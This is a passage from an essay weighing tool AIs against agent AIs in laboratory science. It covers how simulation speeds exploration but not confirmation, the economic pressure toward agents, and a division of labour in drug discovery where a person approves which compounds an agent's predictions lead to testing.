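Using the simulation saved only 20% to 25% of the real trials, so a laboratory that would otherwise need 100 would still need at least 75. When the simulation was too unrealistic, it saved none. For this purpose, robot testing remains slow however fast the simulator is.

Exploration in a field can therefore be fast while confirmation is slow. In the catalyst search that Kavalsky and colleagues modeled, quick approximations likewise replaced most, but not all, of the long calculations. As the approximations improve, there will be more reason to have a person relay only the slow confirmations.

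### Pressure towards agents, or a division of labor

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may delay the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." The pressure does seem to always favor agents, since even a human relay that adds almost no delay requires wages and attention. But it is much weaker on a laboratory that has a person approve each two-day experiment than on a trading firm.

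Tools and agents could also specialize rather than compete. On this view, most of an AI's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict fixed data, which doesn't require it to act, and a comparatively small addition turns that model into a chatbot or an agent. Agents would still be useful but would depend on tools for most of their ability. This is a good answer to the claim that agents must be more intelligent than tools, but it doesn't settle who should run the experiments, since the same model can either recommend a search or carry it out.

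Drug discovery already has some of this division of labor. Boltz-2 is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it only makes predictions, and agents decide when to use it. Müller and colleagues' system can also search for compounds that are for sale. A person could let such an agent make predictions without limit and still decide which compounds to order and test.
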